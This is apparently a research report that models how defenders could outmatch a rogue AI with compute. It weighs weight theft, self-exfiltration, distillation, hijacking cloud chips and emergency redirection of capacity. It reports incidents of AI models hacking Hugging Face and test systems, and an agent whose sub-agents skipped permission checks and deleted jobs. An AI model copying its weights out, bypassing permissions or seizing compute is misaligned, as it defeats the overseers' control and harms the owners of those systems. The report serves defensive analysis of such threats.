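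A thief can also run a stolen model without its safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that report on the security blog ai.rud.is. Fable 5 is for general use, and separate programs block dangerous requests to it. Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Anybody who stole the weights of Fable 5 would thus have Mythos 5. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, since developers train models to refuse certain requests, but Bengio and colleagues note that further training can undo this.

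A rogue system that stole another developer's model might need such training anyway, because the model could refuse to help it. A copy of the rogue system's own weights would presumably share its goals.

If the weights leaked to the public, defenders could download them too. But a law-abiding hospital or bank would hesitate to run stolen software, so the leak would still help the rogue system more than it helped defenders.

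### How far open models trail

The value of a theft also depends on what the rogue system could have downloaded for free. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the gap at three months and 7 points.

The two parts of the newer estimate are slightly inconsistent, because at the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. Measurements of particular skills mostly fall between the two figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open model on its index of hacking skills, six to seven months behind the frontier, and open models about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, according to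 Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Such estimates usually look backwards. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first scored as high as an open one does now. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and nobody could know how long open models would take to reach that score. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 after it came out, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

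Epoch AI's scores suggest how long a stolen model might have kept its advantage. GPT-5 scored 150 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Newer closed models overtook it, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 157 in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 scoring 158 in April. The open model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January, and Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April. For about eight months, twice the average lag, someone who had stolen GPT-5 on its release day might therefore have had a better model than any they could download. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the true period could be much shorter or longer.

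### The running example before and after a theft

Suppose the rogue system starts with the best open-weight model, four months behind the defenders' best. The quality of its model relative to the defenders' best, g, is then about 0.67 by task length and 0.88 by error rate, using the same two conversions as for a lead in training compute. If the rogue system steals the defenders' best model, g rises to 1, then falls again as the defenders bring in newer models.

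The table assumes, as before, that defenders redirect 1% of the fleet, all their systems are trustworthy and β = 0.5.

| Rogue system's model | Months behind | g | Largest handicap offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, before the theft | 4 | 0.67–0.88 | 4.5–5.9 |
| Stolen model, on the day of the theft | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Stolen model, six months later | 6 | 0.55–0.83 | 4.8–7.2 |
| Stolen model, twelve months later | 12 | 0.30–0.69 | 5.8–13 |

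The theft reduces the defenders' advantage by between an eighth and a third. They could make up for it by redirecting between 1.3% and 2.2% of the fleet instead of 1%. If β is 0.25, they would need to redirect between 1.6% and 4.9%.

The rogue system would have no reason to use the stolen model for a whole year, because after about four months it could download one as good. From then on it would be back in the first row of the table. On these assumptions, a single theft gives it a few months of better work. To keep g at 1, it would have to steal each new model as the developer finished it, or keep access to the developer's systems.

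The rogue system could also keep training the stolen model so that it becomes outdated more slowly. But the chips used for training couldn't run copies of the model at the same time, and OpenAI alone has 174 times as many chips to divide between both uses.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The warning concerns rival countries, and it would hold for a thief with no other way to get a good model. But as long as open models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months, a thief gains less than that over what anyone can download. The gain would grow if open developers fell further behind or stopped publishing their weights.

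The gain is also larger if the thief takes a model that most defenders don't have. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The company had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Suppose a model like that is three months ahead of anything available to banks, hospitals and cloud companies. A rogue system that stole it would have a g of 1.1 to 1.35 against them, reducing their advantage from 4 to between 3 and 3.6. The developer's own staff could still use the same model to defend themselves.

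### Other ways to get a good model

Human thieves may break in from outside or already work for the developer. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, before its shares began trading in November 2026, warned investors that people with false identities had applied for jobs there. Anthropic also warned that states and competitors could pressure people after they were hired. But human thieves would take the weights for their own purposes, so a rogue system would gain only if they sold or leaked the weights, or if it had paid for the theft.

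A model that copied its own weights out of its developer's systems would need no accomplice, and it wouldn't have to retrain itself to cooperate. It would have the developer's newest abilities and perhaps some knowledge of the developer's methods. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test setup had given them internet access. The attacks in both reports are better evidence that models can hack than that they can escape, because a model can attack other computers over the internet without moving its own weights, which are normally on different machines from the ones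 where it runs commands.

Another case from Anthropic's August risk report raises more concern about self-copying, although no weights were at stake. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, where nobody was logging or monitoring its work. The agent started other agents that skipped their permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

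Imitation, or distillation, doesn't require the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as collecting a model's outputs and using them to train a different one. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that American security agencies accused six companies in China of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

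Training one model to imitate another can take little computing power. Anthropic counts an imitation attempt as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the imitator's results in coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript had 50,000 tokens, training a model like Qwen3-235B-A22B on all of them once would take about 7 × 10^19 operations, or two days' work for one H100. In practice, holding the model takes more than one chip, but a rogue system with 10,000 chips could repeat the training thousands of times. It would get a partial copy whose quality depends on the model it started from.

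Developers can make imitation harder without denying anyone access. Anthropic shows users a summary of Fable 5's reasoning and has a small model paraphrase much of what Fable 5 writes between its actions. When it trained other models on the altered transcripts, they improved less in coding and hacking than with the unaltered ones, while the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls these defences "not yet highly robust". If some open-weight models keep up partly by imitating closed ones, better defences would widen the gap between the two and make stolen weights more valuable.

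A rogue system could also use a developer's model without having its weights, through an ordinary or stolen account. Anthropic (2026) described cases in a September threat report in which attackers had used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but the company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done if they had taken the weights.

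| Route | Model obtained | What else the rogue system needs | Whether the developer can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by people | The developer's best | Chips, and a thief willing to share | No |
| Copying itself out | The developer's best, with the same goals | Chips | No |
| Imitation | A partial copy | An open model, many transcripts, some training | Only the supply of transcripts |
| Open release | Four to seven months behind | Chips | No |
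| Use through an account | The developer's released models, with safeguards | Money or a stolen key | Yes |

Open release is the only route in the table that involves no crime or deception, and it already provides most of what theft would. A rogue system that wanted to avoid notice might reasonably settle for openly released weights.

### How well developers protect their weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches. They report that data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some improvements could come quickly, but securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have.

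RAND rates the protection of weights on five levels. At level 3, a developer can keep out criminal gangs and other attackers without state backing, while levels 4 and 5 are meant for attacks by states. In December 2026, people familiar with security reviews told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, but Anthropic's own August report doesn't differ much. It says that the company's protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with new hacking methods, and that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them.

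It is an open question whether a rogue AI is more like a criminal gang or a state. The AI would have little money at first, but it might be as good as a state's hackers at finding new software flaws. If it began as the developer's own research assistant, it would also be a sophisticated insider, which is one of the cases that Anthropic excludes.

The company expects protection to get harder. Developers are spreading their models over more data centres, some less secure than others, and models' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive relative to other routes as developers check customers more carefully and make imitating their models less useful.

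Better security would slow developers down. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, who says developers would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

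By the conversions above, a six-week delay lowers the quality of a developer's best model by 4% to 13%. A theft removes between an eighth and a third of the defenders' advantage. If all defenders depended on the delayed model, the delay would hurt them well under half as much as a theft would. It would therefore be worthwhile only if it made theft much less likely, or if a theft could do harm that the break-even condition leaves out.

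### Harms that need only a few copies

One objection is that stolen weights are worth little without chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a nation's power will depend on both the capability of its AI systems and the number of chips it has to run them. Defenders who redirected 1% of the fleet would outnumber a thief with eight H100s and the best model in the world by 20,000 to 1. With β = 0.5, those defenders could offset a handicap of about 140.

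Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless want states to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who could use them to engineer biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. Neither requires a large workforce. When Epoch AI had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turn recent Firefox fixes into working attacks, each attack cost about $1,000, enough to rent an eight-chip server for a little over two days. At that rate, one server could produce more than 150 attacks a year. The ratio of 20,000 to 1 doesn't protect users who haven't installed the fixes.

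Anyone can download GLM 5.3, so a stolen model adds danger only if it can do something harmful that open models can't do yet. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. If so, a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing Mythos 5. But Epoch AI's hacking index puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier, so there may be attacks that only Mythos 5 could carry out.

Defenders can use that interval to repair their software, as large organisations did with Mythos through Project Glasswing. If a rogue system had stolen Mythos's weights on the first day, it could have searched for the same flaws at the same time, and one server might have been enough to find a few that nobody had repaired. Such a theft would barely change the compute ratio, but the defenders would lose four to seven months of exclusive access to the model.

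Stolen weights would help a rogue system less with building weapons. They might provide expert advice, but the system would still need materials, a laboratory and people to work in it. A company that screens DNA orders can refuse a customer, however good the customer's model is.

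## The concentration of AI chips in a few companies as strength and weakness

A rogue system with stolen weights still needs chips to run them on, and five companies own most of the world's AI chips. This concentration makes it easier to keep a rogue system away from large amounts of computing power. But an intruder inside one of those companies could reach far more chips than a rogue system is likely to rent or hijack elsewhere.

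### What is easier with few owners

The simplest advantage of concentration is easier coordination. For every pair of owners to talk directly, five owners need ten conversations, while 1,600 would need about 1.3 million. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, so if they agreed on what signs of a rogue system to look for, their agreement would cover that share.

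Large owners can also afford better security, because much of its cost doesn't depend on the number of chips. Suppose a good security programme costs $500 million a year. Google spent about 180 times that on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, but a small cloud company with 10,000 H100s would pay more for the programme than for its chips. Money doesn't guarantee good security, though. Reviewers doubted that even OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rich companies, could keep out state hackers.

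A cloud provider can also close a customer's account without needing permission to enter anyone else's machines, so the handicap for this kind of defence is small. If the rogue system in the running example rented half of its 10,000 H100e from one provider, closing those accounts would double the compute ratio R from 1,600 to 3,200 and raise the defenders' advantage from 4 to 5.7. The defenders would need no extra chips.

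The provider has to notice the customer first. It knows who pays, how many chips they rent and how much power and network traffic those chips use, but contracts and encryption often prevent it from seeing what the customer is computing. A rogue system could also avoid the five largest companies. Other owners hold 29% of the fleet, or 4.6 million H100e, and the rogue system would need only about 0.2% of that.

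### Checks on cloud customers

In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed rules for cloud companies similar to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), American providers and their foreign resellers would have to identify foreign customers and report transactions that could lead to the training of certain large AI models. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Even if it took effect, a rogue system could avoid the reporting requirement by renting chips only to run a finished model, and it could avoid the identity checks by renting through an American company.

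American officials have made more progress with export controls, which are aimed mainly at China. At the start of 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat cloud services as exports, so a Chinese company could rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to let BIS regulate remote access. The law firm Latham & Watkins said the bill was awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would place lighter requirements on cloud providers. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let them report suspected misuse voluntarily.

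BIS then used its existing powers to issue a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until January. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

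The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or less than a thirteenth of the rogue system's 10,000 H100e. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the rule by renting a few hundred chips at each of several connected sites.

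The threshold is low enough to matter, but the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A rogue AI could hire somebody to set up a company in a country the rule doesn't cover. BIS (2026) also describes the rule as targeting remote access through data centres in third countries, so the rule does little to stop a front company from renting servers inside the United States.

Resellers make it even harder to check who uses the chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. When chips are supplied through a reseller, the supplier may have checked its own customer thoroughly and still not know who is using them. An earlier rule in the Federal Register, on chip exports to China, addresses this by requiring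 the final recipient to screen its own users, which works only if the recipient is honest.

Identity checks would therefore slow a rogue system and create records for investigators, but they probably wouldn't keep it off rented chips altogether. The broadest American version is still a proposal.

### What one intruder could gain

The five hyperscalers' share of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 is 14.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). One percent of that is 142,000 H100e, fourteen times what the rogue system has. A botnet of 10 million TV boxes would provide about 500 H100e.

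If the rogue system took control of those 142,000 H100e, it would have 152,000. The legitimate fleet of 16 million would shrink to about 15.86 million, and R would fall from 1,600 to about 104. Defenders who redirected 1% of their remaining chips would have only slightly more compute than the rogue system. Their advantage would drop from 4 to about 1, and they would have to redirect about 15% of the fleet to restore it. (Counting only chips in service, 1% of the five companies' share is 114,000 H100e, and R would be about 129.)

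An intruder wouldn't have to break into all five companies. Gaining control of one percent of Google's chips, about 50,000 H100e, would reduce R to about 266. Large cloud companies use central management software to decide which programs run on which machines, so an intruder with administrator powers over that software wouldn't need to break into each server separately.

Most large owners of AI chips use Nvidia's, so a flaw in those chips, or in the software that operates them, could let an attacker into several companies at once. But Google relies mainly on its own TPUs, and Epoch AI notes that Amazon also has chips of its own. A flaw specific to Nvidia's chips wouldn't affect those companies' own chips, and a rogue system that seized TPUs would need software that could run its model on them.

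AI systems have already broken into a company's computers without anyone telling them to. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that American lawmakers cited the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face when they introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems. But breaking into a company is easier than keeping control of a large share of its computing power, because customers complain when the work they paid for stops. METR likewise concluded that AI agents inside leading companies couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation.

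Even a short intrusion could be valuable, because 142,000 H100e can do as much work in one day as the rogue system's own chips do in two weeks. If the intruder kept them for two weeks and could use them for a single training run, that run could total about 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has written that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that.

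### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how far one software fault can spread. The failure began in Northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14 and a half hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it started with a timing error in the software that manages DNS records, which computers use to look up each other's addresses.

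One program made plans for these records, and three copies of a second program applied them. One copy was running unusually slowly. While it was still working through an old plan, another copy applied a newer one and started deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the other copy deleted. This removed every address for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Amazon had put the three copies in separate locations for safety, but this didn't prevent the failure because they were all changing the same records.

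Engineers found the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. By then, the system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that it got stuck, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Customers had trouble starting new servers until 1:50 p.m. Some people outside Virginia also could not sign in or query their databases, and heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

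Servers that were already running kept working. In the break-even condition, such an outage reduces the mobilizable share m and leaves R the same. Defensive AI systems already running in Virginia could have continued, but defenders who wanted to start thousands more would have had to wait or use another region.

An attacker could do more damage with the same weakness by choosing when to exploit it and interfering with the repairs, so recovery from a deliberate attack may take longer than half a day. But because one company ran the faulty software everywhere, it could switch off the automation worldwide as soon as it understood the problem.

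### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026

Damage from physical attacks on data centres spreads less widely but takes much longer to repair. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, AWS reported that "objects" had hit one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes the company's notice that firefighters had shut off the building's power and its generators.

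The next day AWS said that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that another drone had damaged a site in Bahrain by striking nearby, according to the statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) also reports water damage from putting out fires.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. The third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

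Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). At the end of April, 31 services in the two countries were still out of order. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reports that AWS advised customers to move to other regions and recover what they could from backups elsewhere.

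In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026) adds in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones.

A similar strike on an AI data centre would destroy chips that take a long time to replace, but the models could survive because a company can keep copies of the weights in several countries. Losing the chips would also matter less than one might expect. The table compares destroying chips with capturing them when defenders redirect 1% of what they have left. The running example's other assumptions are unchanged.

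| Event | Rogue system's H100e afterwards | R | Defenders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,600 | 4.0 |
| Loss of a site as large as Colossus 2 (1.2 million H100e) | 10,000 | 1,480 | 3.8 |
| Loss of all the hyperscalers' chips | 10,000 | 464 | 2.2 |
| Capture of 1% of Google's chips | 60,000 | 266 | 1.6 |
| Capture of 1% of the hyperscalers' chips | 152,000 | 104 | 1.0 |

Destroying chips only shrinks the legitimate fleet, while capturing them also makes the small rogue system many times larger. On these assumptions, capturing about 24,000 H100e would reduce the defenders' advantage as much as destroying every chip the five hyperscalers own. The calculation leaves out the harm to hospitals, banks and everyone else who relies on those companies' services.

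### Concentrated and dispersed fleets

Suppose one fleet of 16 million H100e has five owners with 3.2 million each, and another has 1,600 owners with 10,000 each.

| | Five owners | 1,600 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Owners an inspector has to visit | 5 | 1,600 |
| Share of the fleet lost if one owner's systems all fail | 20% | 0.06% |
| Owners who must agree to redirect half the fleet | 3 | 800 |
| Defenders' advantage if an intruder captures 1% of one owner's chips | 1.9 | 4.0 |

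Governments would find the concentrated fleet easier to monitor, but its owners might find it harder to notice an intruder. A rogue system that takes 10,000 H100e from a large owner uses only 0.3% of that owner's chips, and the owner might mistake the loss for a faulty batch or an accounting error. To get as much from the dispersed fleet, the system would have to take everything one owner has, or a few chips from each of hundreds of owners.

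Concentration makes losses rarer but larger. If each owner has a 1% chance per year of losing 1% of its chips to an intruder, the dispersed and concentrated fleets both lose 1,600 H100e a year on average. The dispersed fleet loses about that much in a typical year, which is minor. The concentrated fleet loses nothing in about 19 years out of 20, but loses 32,000 H100e at once in the other. Concentration may still be safer if large owners spend their security budgets well, because better security could make such a loss much rarer.

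Having many owners doesn't protect against a flaw in software that they all use. An intruder who exploited it to capture 1% of every owner's chips would gain 160,000 H100e from either fleet. The concentrated fleet could probably recover faster, since the repair would be installed by five expert teams rather than 1,600 teams of varying skill. But if all five installed a faulty update at the same time, they could disable the whole fleet, so even in an emergency they would do well to test each update on a few machines first.

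The concentrated fleet can also act faster if its owners agree. But if one of the five refuses to help, the defenders' advantage falls from 4 to about 3.6, whereas a single refusal among 1,600 owners makes almost no difference. Large owners can get some of the benefits of dispersion by dividing their fleets into parts with separate administrators and different management software. The Amazon outage shows why they should check that these parts are independent.

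An owner that abuses its power is a greater danger in the concentrated fleet. If one of the five turned all its chips against the others, they would have to redirect a quarter of theirs to match it, while in the dispersed fleet the others would need to redirect only 0.06%. Customer checks wouldn't help, because the owner would be carrying them out. Defenders would need outside inspectors, employees willing to report wrongdoing, and a government able to intervene.

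## How much commercial computing power could be redirected in a crisis

The companies that own most of the world's AI chips could in principle use them all against a rogue AI, but almost every chip is already used for something else. Nominal compute is all the compute that legitimate actors have in operation, which is 16 million H100e in the running example. Mobilizable compute is the part they could switch to defence in the time available, and m is the ratio of mobilizable to nominal compute. In the running example, m is mostly 1%, but its true value depends on whether defenders have a day, a month or a year.

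### What keeps chips from changing jobs

Loading a model onto more chips of a type it already runs on should take hours. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Claude runs on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so Anthropic could use most kinds of chip in the fleet. A developer whose software works only on Nvidia's chips might need months to adapt it to the others.

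New users also need accounts, and staff to help them. Arranging this usually took a day or two per project at the supercomputer centres that helped pandemic researchers in 2020, according to *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022). Security checks take longer when the model would be dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April. Eight weeks later, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more, each of which first had to meet its security requirements.

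Contracts can tie up chips for months. Either SpaceX or Anthropic must give 90 days' notice to end their rental agreement for the Colossus 1 data centre, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Newly bought chips avoid this problem but take time to install. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late that year it took only weeks.

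Some chips should not be redirected, however much time defenders have, because hospitals, banks and emergency services depend on them. Few of the rest are likely to be idle, since the rent for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026. The easiest chips to redirect are probably those that developers use for their own experiments, because pausing an experiment doesn't break customer contracts or interrupt a service. Chips used to select advertisements and recommend videos would be next, since redirecting them would lose their owners a lot of money but wouldn't put anyone in danger.

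### The supercomputing consortium of 2020

The closest precedent for redirecting computers in an emergency is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free use of supercomputers and cloud services. IBM and others began discussing the idea on 11 and 12 March 2020, and the White House backed it on 17 March. The first research proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started two days later, about two weeks after the discussions began.

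All members of the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium joined voluntarily. The founders included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA, two universities and five national laboratories. insideHPC's *IBM, DOE Launch COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020) put the initial capacity at 16 systems with 34,000 graphics processors and more than 330 petaflops, or 330 quadrillion operations per second. By July, Japan's Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had joined, and the total was at least 485 petaflops, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020). By November, the consortium had 43 members and 600 petaflops, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020).

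The organisers could move quickly because members agreed to a simple statement instead of signing formal contracts. They would provide their machines and expertise for free, at their own risk and without liability to each other. The consortium also borrowed an application system that already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year. Scientists reviewed each proposal for merit, and a second committee matched it with a suitable computer.

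Nobody knows how much of the pledged capacity researchers used. The organisers had no time to connect the members' machines to a shared accounting system, so they never collected overall usage data. The pledged machines also had other users, so 600 petaflops is an upper limit on the computing power that went to pandemic research. If members rated their machines in 64-bit arithmetic, as supercomputer centres usually do, 600 petaflops is about what 9,000 H100s can do in that format. The largest effort of its kind would then have been slightly smaller than the rogue system in the running example.

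The consortium supported more than 115 projects, but its organisers describe the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic as mixed. Projects that used patient data did less well than the rest, although they could have helped people soonest. Their researchers often lacked experience with supercomputers, privacy rules restricted their data, and they had weak links to doctors and emergency agencies. Network logs might present a similar problem in a defence against a rogue AI, because companies would have to share them before anyone could search them for intruders on another organisation's chips.

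Working without contracts also limited the consortium to open, publishable research, which ruled out confidential work by drug companies. Defenders could hardly accept that rule, because a rogue system could read whatever they published. They would need confidentiality agreements and would have to check that applicants for computing time weren't working for the rogue system.

### Plans for a standing reserve

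In *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the American government, proposed making this kind of response permanent. The proposed reserve was modeled on the Merchant Marine, the civilian fleet that the United States can use to carry supplies in wartime. Governments, universities and companies would join in advance, agree on terms for urgent use, including payment, and keep trained staff ready.

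Planners had learned from the consortium that borrowing computers burdens other people. OODA Loop's *Inspired by COVID-19 HPC Consortium, Cabinet-level National Science and Technology Council's Blueprint* reports that the emergency work significantly affected staff workloads and the communities that the computers normally served.

Five years after the blueprint, the reserve has only a pilot office. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, says the office's task is to "envision a pathway" to rapid access. The office's members include the Army, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. It has run a tabletop exercise, with a report in December 2024, and held a workshop in March 2025, but neither put any computers on standby.

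Keeping 1% of the fleet idle for an emergency would cost $3.5 billion a year, at $2.50 per H100e per hour. Paying for the right to interrupt other users would be cheaper. If customers accepted that risk for a 10% discount, the same reserve would cost about $350 million a year, and the chips would do ordinary work until defenders needed them. Cloud companies already sell some capacity at a discount on the condition that they can take it back at short notice.

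### What governments can order

The strongest relevant American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Title I of the Act lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. A president could use it to rent 160,000 H100e for defence ahead of other customers. At $2.50 per H100e per hour, this would cost $9.6 million a day, which is small for a national emergency.

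The Act doesn't let the government seize a data centre. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the original version let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. The government would therefore remain a customer and depend on the owner's staff to run the machines.

It is less certain whether Title I of the Defense Production Act covers computing power. The President must find that the "material" is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Computing time isn't a material in the everyday sense, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* describes Title I as also covering equipment and services, and renting out chips looks like a service. Rising rental prices would help the government argue that chips are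 scarce.

It would be harder to compel a developer to provide its model on the government's terms. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes an ultimatum the Pentagon gave Anthropic in February 2026. Officials warned that they might use the Act to gain broader authority over the company's products, even without its approval. Courthouse News reports that some experts considered this use unprecedented and open to legal challenge. If officials obtained chips but no closed model, they could still run an open-weight one.

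The law may also be out of force when defenders need it. Its main powers lapsed in October and November 2025. They were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December in a stopgap law, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A few sections have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One of them covers voluntary agreements between the government and industry, which could let rival companies plan a joint response even during a lapse.

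A bill to renew the Act until 2031 would also narrow Title I. The President could use it only after declaring a national emergency or natural disaster, or during an official public health emergency. A rogue AI that had not yet done visible damage might not seem to justify a declaration, even though early action would help most. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August.

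Governments can stop an AI service more easily than they can redirect one. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after the government imposed export controls on them. An order like this frees the chips that were running the models but doesn't put them to defensive use. It could even lower m, because organisations that used those models to find flaws in their software would have to stop.

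For now, the American government seems more likely to ask companies for help than to order them to provide it. In September 2026, the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

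### How fast Colossus 1 changed hands

Companies can move a great deal of computing power quickly when both sides gain from it. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026) that it would rent all of Colossus 1. It expected to have the more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at the site within the month. According to the SpaceX filing, capacity would ramp up during May and June, so the full handover may have taken nearly two months. The companies must also have spent some time negotiating before the announcement.

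Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100e, or 1.9% of the fleet in the running example. A single agreement between two companies therefore moved almost twice as much computing power as defenders get by redirecting 1% of the fleet. If defenders had used all of it, their advantage would have been about 5.5 instead of 4.

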